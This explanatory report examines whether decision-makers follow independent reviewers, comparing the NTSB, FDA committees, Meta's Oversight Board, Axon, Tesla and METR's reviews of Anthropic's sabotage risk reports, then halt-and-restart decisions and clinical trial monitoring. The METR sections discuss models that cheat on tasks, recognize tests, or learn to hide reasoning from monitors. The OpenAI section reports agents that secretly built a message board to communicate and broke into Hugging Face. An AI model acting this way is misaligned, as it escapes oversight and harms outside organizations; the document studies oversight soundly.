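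The rate also depends on how researchers treat tied votes. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counts a tie as a disagreement, while Daval and colleagues leave ties out. Counting their five ties as disagreements would have lowered their rate from 88% to 86%. Reducing a meeting to one yes-or-no question also loses a lot of information. Zhang told Brennan that her study would miss the doubts that members expressed about their own votes.

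The NTSB's rate has different problems. One is that the NTSB itself judges whether its recommendations have been followed. It could accept weak responses, or recommend only changes that recipients were likely to make. The responses it has publicly rejected suggest that it can be strict. In 2021, for example, it asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about an accident and stress the existing guidance on airlines going through upheaval, such as a merger or high staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had already described the accident in a daily message to employees. The NTSB closed the case and rated the response unacceptable, because the message had gone out before the recommendation and had not stressed the guidance.

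A more serious problem is that the 82% leaves out every recommendation that is still open. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Department of Transportation's agencies were open with an unacceptable response. An agency can refuse a recommendation for years without affecting the success rate, as the Coast Guard did until 2025. If 82% of about 13,000 closed recommendations succeeded, then about 10,700 of the 15,700 issued have succeeded, or 68%. This is a rough estimate, because the NTSB may count a closed recommendation once for each recipient and some of the open ones will still succeed, but it is a fairer measure of how much of the NTSB's advice people have followed so far.

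The rate can also understate the NTSB's influence, because some improvements follow from its work without a formal recommendation. The NTSB recorded 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a train hit the barrier at the end of the line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the transit agency worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for trains approaching its terminal stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour.

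### Acceptance, completion and safety

A decision-maker can accept a recommendation but never carry it out, or carry it out without making anyone safer. The September 2022 crash of a de Havilland Otter seaplane in Washington state, which killed all ten people aboard, illustrates the difference. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, a small ring was missing from the mechanism that controlled part of the tail, so two parts unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control.

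The NTSB asked the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, for better maintenance instructions. The company agreed and rewrote its manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. The NTSB closed three recommendations in April 2026, more than three years after the crash. The closures show that the recommendations were accepted and carried out. Showing an effect on safety would require checking whether mechanics follow the new instructions and whether fewer of these mechanisms fail. Fatal failures of one part in one type of aircraft are rare, so even several years without another crash would be little evidence that the new instructions had worked.

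The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, acknowledges that her agency measures success by accidents that don't happen, which makes its full effect difficult to quantify. Similarly, the FDA studies measure how often the agency followed a vote, but not whether patients did better when it did.

### When advice is most likely to work

Agreement among reviewers is the best-supported predictor of whether advice is followed. Zhang and her co-authors found, across hundreds of votes, that the FDA departed from its committees' advice more often when their members were divided. This doesn't prove that unanimity persuades anyone, because advisers also tend to agree when the evidence is clear. But a review body that doesn't publish how many members supported its conclusion leaves out information that decision-makers seem to respond to.

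Officials can act quickly after a recent accident, at least on narrow recommendations. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations about keeping helicopters away from aircraft using one of the runways. Homendy reports that the secretary of transportation acted immediately.

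The NTSB finished its investigation of the midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport (DCA) in January 2026 and made 50 recommendations. One would require equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that, in simulations, this equipment could have warned the pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The Senate and the House each passed a bill in response, but they had not agreed on a final version by their August recess, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. The NTSB complained in a July statement that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the problems that had contributed to the accident.

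Both sets of recommendations came from the same disaster, so public alarm alone can't explain the different results. The urgent recommendations were narrow, and the secretary could act on them without Congress. Cost probably matters too, and the Arnolt Center cites it as a reason for long delays in aviation safety. But even specific, inexpensive requests can fail. The FAA didn't satisfy the NTSB in 2021, though doing so would have taken little more than a second message to its inspectors. Specific wording mainly makes it easier to tell whether the recipient has done what the reviewer asked.

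There is less evidence that a public reply or a deadline makes agencies accept more advice. The FDA follows its committees about as often as others follow the NTSB, even though studies of the committees' votes describe no duty to answer them in public. The secretary of transportation must answer the NTSB by a deadline but need not adopt its recommendations, and the NTSB says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years. The duty to reply does clearly create a public record, where anyone can read why the FAA refused a recommendation and why the NTSB found its reasons inadequate. Reporters have used those records to show which agencies resist the most.

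Nobody has tested these conditions separately, so their effects on an AI company are conjecture. The FDA, the secretary of transportation and the secretary of energy all answer to Congress, which can call them to a hearing or cut their budgets. De Havilland Canada, a private company, followed the NTSB's advice, but regulators can ground its aircraft. An AI developer that had to publish its reasons for rejecting advice would face less pressure than any of them unless a regulator, a court or its customers could act on those reasons.

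## When have AI companies and public bodies followed their reviewers?

In five well-documented cases, decision-makers mostly followed advice that required little of them and resisted advice that would have limited something they wanted to do. Anthropic corrected its risk reports after METR criticized them, but has been slower to provide the stronger evidence METR asked for. Meta follows its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts but does not always follow its advice on policy. West Midlands Police, in England, gave up a crime prediction tool that had already failed. Axon announced armed drones for schools weeks after its ethics board voted against a much smaller trial, and Tesla went years without answering the NTSB's recommendations.

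### METR's pilot review of Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own does something that later contributes to a catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using, so METR's answer could not delay a release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for duties the company might have later.

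According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the complete report, an internal critique of it, and sample data from its tests. METR also asked the company to confirm each assumption on a checklist, including that Anthropic had not penalized the model during training for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. A model penalized for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and anyone who monitors its reasoning would then miss the cheating.

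Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the amount might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. Anthropic (2025) wrote that METR's questions had exposed "internal miscommunications" about it and had helped speed up changes in its practices. The company had already moved away from this kind of pressure in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

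This is the best evidence in any of METR's reviews that an outsider can find something a developer doesn't know about itself. METR found it by asking a precise question and not accepting a short answer. Testing the finished model probably would not have revealed it.

METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account roughly matched the checklist. METR could not check some of the evidence, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

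METR agreed that the risk from both models was very low. Its final review still listed three "significant" issues, meaning doubts that weaken a claim without overturning the report's conclusion:

- Opus 4 might have learned to hide a bad goal instinctively, without reasoning about it in writing.
- It might recognize tests and behave well in them more often than Anthropic allowed for.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or corrupting the training data of future models.

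An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the final version. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of those in the draft.

The problem with training came back, though. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two later errors ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). One exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the system that scored its training in about 8% of episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The other affected far fewer episodes, in Opus 4.6 alone. Readers disagreed about whether the larger error could have changed the models' behavior much. The post praises Anthropic for disclosing the errors and notes that the company doesn't rely heavily on chains of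 thought in its risk reports. But it also estimates that one person could have built a process to catch most such errors in a couple of weeks. Anthropic had accepted METR's advice without making sure its training systems followed it.

### The two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). METR officially began its review the next day, when the model was already public. It sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic replied with a revised report on March 3.

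METR then published a separate review of each version. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review, because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This is good practice, because if a reviewer publishes only its opinion of the corrected version, readers can't tell how many mistakes the developer made on its own.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections. The first was that many of Anthropic's tests for bad goals used artificial scenarios, which the model might recognize as artificial, and that outside testing had found misbehavior Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 attempts at METR's tasks and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

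METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. According to the first review, all five changed their answers to no after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

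METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it before a release, so a reviewer advising on whether to release the model would have had a weaker case for saying yes.

The first review lists eight significant issues. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two of them and six minor ones. One of the two significant issues was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of bad goals mainly in reinforcement learning, though earlier stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly said which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

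Anthropic could not fix most of the remaining significant issues by editing. It would have needed new experiments to find out how often the model recognized tests, or how well it could reason without revealing its thoughts. But it could have fixed one issue by adding a sentence. In its 2025 report, Anthropic had made its conclusion depend on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. METR asked Anthropic to restore that condition, but the issue is not among those METR removed.

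### The review of automated research

METR's harshest review concerned one section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Its own testing persuaded it, together with the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

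The section relied on the same survey of 16 employees, and this time METR saw the questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who saw a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to give the same answer as someone who saw a 49% chance. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out, and Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk.

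One of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR also disputed the section's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. But research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the programming, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction.

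METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and wrote an updated review on that assumption. The update removed one significant issue and one minor one but kept four significant issues. METR shared both versions with Anthropic on April 27, more than seven weeks after the review began. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the section did not cover.

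### What Anthropic changed

| METR's request | What followed |
|---|---|
| Avoid training pressure on chains of thought | Anthropic changed its practice, but errors exposed later models to the same pressure |
| Tell the public more about redacted evidence on Opus 4 | Anthropic described what it had shown METR |
| Explain which abilities sabotage would require | METR dropped the issue after Anthropic revised the report |
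| Report the employee survey accurately | METR expected a correction |
| Find better ways to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities | Anthropic still lacked them in August 2026 |
| Limit Anthropic's control over METR's reviews to redactions | Anthropic later gave up its veto over findings by METR's embedded staff |

METR's request for better measurements is the most revealing. In October 2025 METR recommended tests that could set an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. In March it asked for something more rigorous than a survey, and in May it recommended other measures, such as tracking how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used computing power. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than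 it had been in earlier reports. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. The problem had become worse in the ten months since METR first raised it, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored METR, because such tests are hard to build.

METR accepted a general veto by Anthropic over the publication of both its 2026 reviews while the two organizations were still trying out the process, but Anthropic didn't use it. METR rephrased one minor issue in the Opus 4.6 review to protect confidential information, and the review of automated research had no redactions. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

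None of the three reviews tested what Anthropic would do if METR told it to withdraw a model. METR never used its most serious rating, "critical", which it reserves for issues that make it significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion. Anthropic had also invited all three reviews. Its policy now lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand a review, but after the August risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not done so.

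### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Board's policy recommendations. A case from 2023 shows the difference. That January, Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy.

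The Board had the video and Meta's account of its reasoning, which was most of what it needed to judge the post. In June it ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but in August refused to suspend the accounts, arguing that a suspension would not be consistent with its rules on public figures. Suspending a head of government was riskier for Meta than removing one post, because it could have damaged the company's position in the whole country and set a precedent for others.

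The Board knows less when it reviews Meta's systems. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a program that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Press reports had revealed much more about the program than Meta had told the Board. Meta then asked the Board for advice on cross-check, and in 2023 agreed to adopt all or part of 26 of its 32 recommendations. A reviewer can apparently still have influence after discovering that a company misled it, at least if press coverage has made the subject embarrassing.

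By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its recommendations at least in part. That figure leaves out decisions on which Meta never sought the Board's advice. In January 2025, for example, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These were among Meta's most important policy decisions in years, and the Board criticized Meta that April for announcing them hastily and outside its usual procedure.

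### West Midlands Police

West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. Its members come from fields such as law, computer science and community work. They advise on the force's data projects and publish their papers and minutes, but the chief constable decides what to do.

In one of its early cases, the committee reviewed a model to predict which known offenders would go on to commit more harmful crimes. It raised concerns and asked for more detail about the model's purpose and benefits. Delay at that stage caused the force little disruption because officers were not yet relying on the scores.

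In 2020, the force was leading a national project, funded by the Home Office, to predict who would commit violence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had claimed high accuracy, but then found a coding error in the system's training data. Once they corrected it, fewer than one in five of the people the system flagged in the West Midlands were true positives. The committee unanimously rejected the proposal, and the police stopped developing the system in its existing form. They had never used it in operations.

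The committee gave clear advice and the police acted consistently with it. But the developers had found the error themselves, and few police forces would want a tool that was wrong more than four times out of five. The case would be better evidence of the committee's influence if the tool had worked well and the committee had objected on fairness grounds.

The committee also depends on the force for its evidence. In this case the developers reported their own mistake. If they hadn't, a committee that reads proposals and asks questions at meetings might not have found it.

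### Axon

Axon's ethics board had some early success. In 2019 it recommended that the company not put facial recognition on police body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups of people. Axon agreed to give up this possible product, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, also considered it unreliable.

The board's advice on drones was less welcome. Axon had consulted it about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with tasers in situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. After studying the idea for more than a year, the board voted eight to four against the trial in spring 2022.

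On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced it had begun developing taser drones to stop school shootings. The plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected, and would have put the drones in schools and connected them to a network of cameras. Smith argued that the country needed a new answer to mass shootings and that a public debate should begin at once. The board learned of the plan too late to review it properly, and publicly criticized it the same day.

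On June 5 Smith said that Axon was pausing the project. Nine members of the board resigned anyway the next day, saying they had lost faith that Axon would listen. The resignations came after the pause, so they can't have caused it, but the threat of them might have. The public criticism might have too, and it came from many people besides the board.

The resignations also ended the board's influence over what Axon did next. The company replaced the board with a new advisory council. It later bought Sky-Hero, which makes drones for indoor use, in 2023 and Dedrone, which specializes in detecting hostile drones, in 2024. Drones are clearly still part of Axon's plans, though neither purchase means that it has revived the taser drone.

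Axon also stopped following the 2019 advice on facial recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Axon could point to improvements in the technology since 2019, but a company that accepts advice voluntarily can decide by itself when the advice no longer applies.

### Tesla and the National Transportation Safety Board

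In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The NTSB found that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of them. The investigators had the wreckage and strong legal powers, but still relied on Tesla to decode the car's data because only Tesla had the software.

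In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers prevent drivers from using their driver-assistance systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, and find better ways to detect whether a driver was paying attention.

The other five companies replied, but Tesla had sent no formal reply by February 2020, when the NTSB met to discuss another fatal Autopilot crash, in Mountain View, California. In October 2021, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, still asking for an answer. The company didn't explain its silence. It had long argued that Autopilot made driving safer and that drivers were responsible for staying alert, so it may have disagreed. Strict limits on where Autopilot worked would also have made a popular feature less attractive.

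The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, though carmakers usually agree to one without an order. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or a similar feature hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, while disputing the agency's analysis. It sent the cars a software update with more warnings and stricter checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

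The recall addressed much of what the NTSB had asked for more than six years earlier. The NTSB deserves some of the credit, because it had described the problem publicly and in detail long before NHTSA acted. But Tesla changed its cars only after NHTSA, which had power over it, had built a case. In April 2024, after further crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked.

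### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cost of following the advice | Publicity | Could the reviewer leave? | Could another body compel a change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic | Low for edits, higher for new tests | METR published its reviews | Yes, but it would lose access | Not easily at the time | Edits made, harder requests often still open |
| Oversight Board and Meta | Low for one post, often high for policy | High | Members could resign | Not usually | Rulings followed, recommendations often |
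| Ethics committee and West Midlands Police | Low, since the tool had failed | Published minutes, some press | Members could resign | The commissioner could press the chief constable | Tool dropped |
| Ethics board and Axon | A new product | Very high | Yes, and nine members did | Not directly | Project paused |
| NTSB and Tesla | Limits on a popular feature | High | It didn't need Tesla's cooperation to stay involved | Yes, NHTSA | Changes after six years |

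How much a decision-maker would have to give up, in money or otherwise, fits the results better than anything else in the table. Tesla, for example, could update two million cars without bringing them into a workshop, so the main loss was in what drivers could do. Every decision-maker except Tesla accepted some advice that required little sacrifice, and the clearest refusals concerned products or policies that mattered to the company.

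Publicity seems to work best when a decision is recent and the company cares what its critics think. Axon paused its project within three days of announcing it, but Tesla didn't reply even after years of public criticism from a respected government agency.

A reviewer can threaten to resign, but it can carry out that threat only once. METR has never had to resign as a reviewer of Anthropic, while Axon's board did resign and gave up its access by doing so. Resigning is most useful to a reviewer when outsiders will notice and the developer needs a replacement those outsiders will trust.

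The Tesla case is the strongest evidence for having a second authority that can compel a change. Tesla ignored one agency but agreed to a recall for another, NHTSA, on a closely related problem. The comparison is imperfect because NHTSA also had several more years of crashes to draw on.

These five cases were selected and have unusually full public records, so they can't show how often decision-makers follow advice. A company that quietly cancels a product after a private warning, or quietly ignores the warning, leaves no public record. The cases also differ in several ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of cost, publicity or legal power. In none of them did a reviewer's advice alone permanently stop a system that the decision-maker believed in and wanted to use.

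## How should the decision to stop or restart a system be reviewed?

A system that may be causing serious harm should usually stop before the review begins, and restart only after someone independent has examined the evidence. A short halt is much less disruptive than a permanent shutdown, so weaker evidence can justify it. Vaccine trials work roughly this way. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work after their models broke into other organizations' systems, but neither company needed an outsider's approval to start again.

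### Why a stop is harder to review than a release

Before a release, reviewers have to predict what a system will do. When someone proposes stopping it, reviewers can usually look at what it has already done, which is better evidence, but they have less time to interpret it. METR took more than seven weeks to review one section of an Anthropic risk report, and a system that is already hurting people could do a lot more damage in that time.

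An abrupt stop can hurt people who depend on the system, but planning can limit the harm. A hospital that uses software to sort urgent patients, for example, can keep a manual fallback or switch off only the function that went wrong. An AI company can cut off a model's internet access while keeping the model running.

The person who decides whether to stop a system is often the one who approved it. Stopping it means admitting that the approval may have been a mistake, but waiting for more evidence doesn't.

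### How strong does a warning have to be?

Suppose a company runs an AI system that has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. Stopping the system would prevent the harm but cost $50 million. The company should stop the system if the probability of harm is above 5%, because 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. At 2%, the expected harm is $20 million, so the company should keep the system running.

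Now a reviewer investigates. It catches 80% of real dangers, but it also raises a false alarm about 10% of safe systems. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 20 are dangerous and the reviewer warns about 16 of them. It also warns about 98 of the 980 safe ones. The chance that a warning is correct is:

16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

That is well above 5%, so the company should stop. If the reviewer instead raised false alarms about 40% of safe systems, it would wrongly warn about 392 of them:

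16 / (16 + 392) = 3.9%

The company should then keep the system running, even though the reviewer catches just as many real dangers as before. With these costs, a warning justifies a stop only if the false-alarm rate is below about 31%.

Following the first reviewer's advice would cut the company's expected loss from $20 million to $9.7 million, while following the second's would raise it to $24.4 million. So a company that ignores a warning isn't necessarily reckless, and a reviewer that wants companies to act on its warnings needs to show that it rarely raises false alarms.

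If most of the harm fell on other people and the company expected to pay only a tenth of the $1 billion, it would stop only when the probability was above 50%. It would then ignore even the better reviewer's warning. This is a good reason to give a public authority the power to order a stop.

### Halting first and reviewing before a restart

So far the company has had to choose between keeping the system running and shutting it down for good. It could also order a provisional halt, which lasts until someone has reviewed the evidence.

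Suppose a full review takes ten days, and halting the system for that long costs $5 million. If the system is dangerous, there is a 20% chance that it causes the $1 billion harm during those ten days. Halting is worthwhile if the probability that the system is dangerous is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of 20% of $1 billion is $5 million. This is half the threshold for a permanent stop.

| What the company knows | Probability of danger | Stop for good? | Halt for ten days? |
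|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2% | No | No |
| Warning from the reviewer with 40% false alarms | 3.9% | No | Yes |
| Warning from the reviewer with 10% false alarms | 14% | Yes | Yes |

A warning that is too unreliable to justify a shutdown can still justify a halt. A company could therefore let a fast but error-prone automatic monitor halt a system, then have slower, more careful reviewers decide what to do next.

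This doesn't work if even a short halt is very expensive. If ten days without the system cost $50 million, perhaps because an emergency service relied on it, the threshold would be 25%, and neither reviewer's warning would be enough to justify a halt. A good manual fallback lowers the cost of a halt, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

Halting the system first also gives the developer a reason to share evidence, because the developer then has to persuade someone that restarting it is safe. If the system were left on, the developer could keep it running by saying little.

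A halt needs a deadline, because otherwise a temporary stop can become permanent without anyone justifying it. But if the system restarts automatically at the deadline, the developer can wait out the halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting only an independent body extend an emergency stop, which avoids both problems.

### The boards that watch clinical trials

Medical researchers have long experience of stopping trials on incomplete evidence. In a large drug trial, some patients get the new drug and others get a placebo or an existing treatment. Usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which, and the sponsor (the company or institute paying for the trial) doesn't see each group's results until the end.

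A data and safety monitoring board does see them. This small group of outside doctors and statisticians meets at planned points during the trial and recommends whether the sponsor should continue, change or stop it. The sponsor makes the decision.

The board reviewing a drug trial sees early results that the sponsor does not, whereas an AI developer usually knows more than its reviewer. A sponsor that saw early results might change the trial to favor its drug, and doctors who heard that the drug was doing well might refuse to give their patients a placebo. Keeping the results from the sponsor also makes the board's advice hard to reject, because a sponsor that ignored a recommendation to stop would be treating patients against the advice of the people who had seen the results.

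In the 1980s many doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. An American trial tested this, and in 1989 its board recommended stopping both drugs early. The investigators reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. A single doctor would have had trouble noticing the difference, because some heart attack survivors die whatever treatment they get.

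### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Each time a board checks a trial's results, it has another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the board will stop the trial if the groups differ by an amount that would arise by chance only 5% of the time. With one check, the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

If the board checked five separate trials, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. But within one trial, each check includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. If the checks are equally spaced, the correlation between the first and fifth results is √(1/5), or 0.45, and between the fourth and fifth it is √(4/5), or 0.89. Taking this into account, the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that five checks give a false alarm about 14% of the time.

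Boards correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each check. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every check. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is extremely strict at first and becomes easier to meet as evidence builds. With five checks, both methods keep the total probability of a false alarm at 5%.

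| Check | Total false alarms if every check uses the 5% level | Level needed to stop (Pocock) | Level needed to stop (O'Brien-Fleming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 11% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 13% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early than the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which prevents a board from overreacting to the first few patients and leaves the final check almost as easy to pass as if it were the only one. Boards often stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, and they treat the boundary as a guide rather than an automatic rule.

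An AI company that checks a system every day has the same problem. For a medical chatbot, for example, it could decide in advance how often to measure the rate of unsafe advice and how high that rate must be to trigger a halt. For dangerous systems, a boundary like Pocock's would probably be better than O'Brien-Fleming's, which would almost never allow a halt in the first days.

Neither method helps much with a catastrophe that has never happened, since there is no rate to measure. Both methods also assume that the treatment stays the same, but AI companies often update their models.

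### AstraZeneca's vaccine trials

AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trials included a provisional halt and a public dispute with a monitoring board. On September 6, 2020, the company paused vaccinations worldwide after a British volunteer developed an unexplained illness. In Britain, an independent committee advised the medicines regulator that the trial could safely continue, and the trial there restarted after six days. The American trial stayed on hold for 47 days, until the FDA allowed it to resume on October 23.

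AstraZeneca stopped quickly because it could act alone. It needed a regulator's agreement to restart, though, and the American delay shows how harmful waiting for that agreement can be during a pandemic.

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic Covid-19 in the American trial. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to mid-February. The trial's monitoring board had seen newer results and wrote to the company and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which was helping to oversee the trial. Just after midnight, the institute announced the board's concern that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information.

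In its letter, which the press soon obtained, the board put the vaccine's effectiveness at 69% to 74% and called the company's choice of data potentially misleading. AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis on March 25, reporting 76% effectiveness based on 190 cases.

The board may have overreacted. The new figure was only three percentage points lower than the first, and the quarrel may have made people more nervous about a vaccine that worked. But the board got AstraZeneca to publish newer data within three days. It could do this because it had seen the results itself and could take its concerns to a public body that the company didn't control.

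### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with regulators the next day. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the company showed it the video only up to the taxi's first stop. Cruise said it had shown the complete video. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the complete video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the United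 States.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the complete video at several meetings but had internet problems. The staff didn't mention the dragging because they wanted the video to "speak for itself". More than 100 employees already knew what had happened. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

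Cruise's cars therefore kept running for 22 days after the crash. For the first 11, the DMV did not know the most important fact, which was that the car had driven off with the person it hit underneath it. The car may have had no chance to avoid someone another driver had thrown in front of it, but driving off afterward showed that it had a dangerous fault. The DMV took another 11 days to stop the cars after it had the complete video. A provisional halt on October 3 would have cost Cruise some revenue, but it would have given the company a strong reason to show the DMV everything immediately.

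Cruise faced no financial penalties until 2024, when it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It also admitted submitting a false report to the federal agency and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The total of about $2.1 million was small for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm. It never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

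### OpenAI's first restart

In July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests without understanding what had just gone wrong. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, security staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuild also wiped a message board the agents had secretly set up to communicate. The agents had built a new one by July 8.

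In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled the July crash and decided on the restart either didn't know this or didn't realize its significance. Before the tests resumed, a reviewer could have asked each team what it had seen and might have found the connection between the message board and the crash.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It already monitored many training runs this way, but not the tests involved.

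Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, after a separate alert about its own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Developers usually know more about their systems than anyone else, but in this case Hugging Face found out about the attack first.

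### What the outside investigators saw

On July 29, ten days after it began stopping the tests, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any information that wasn't already public. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

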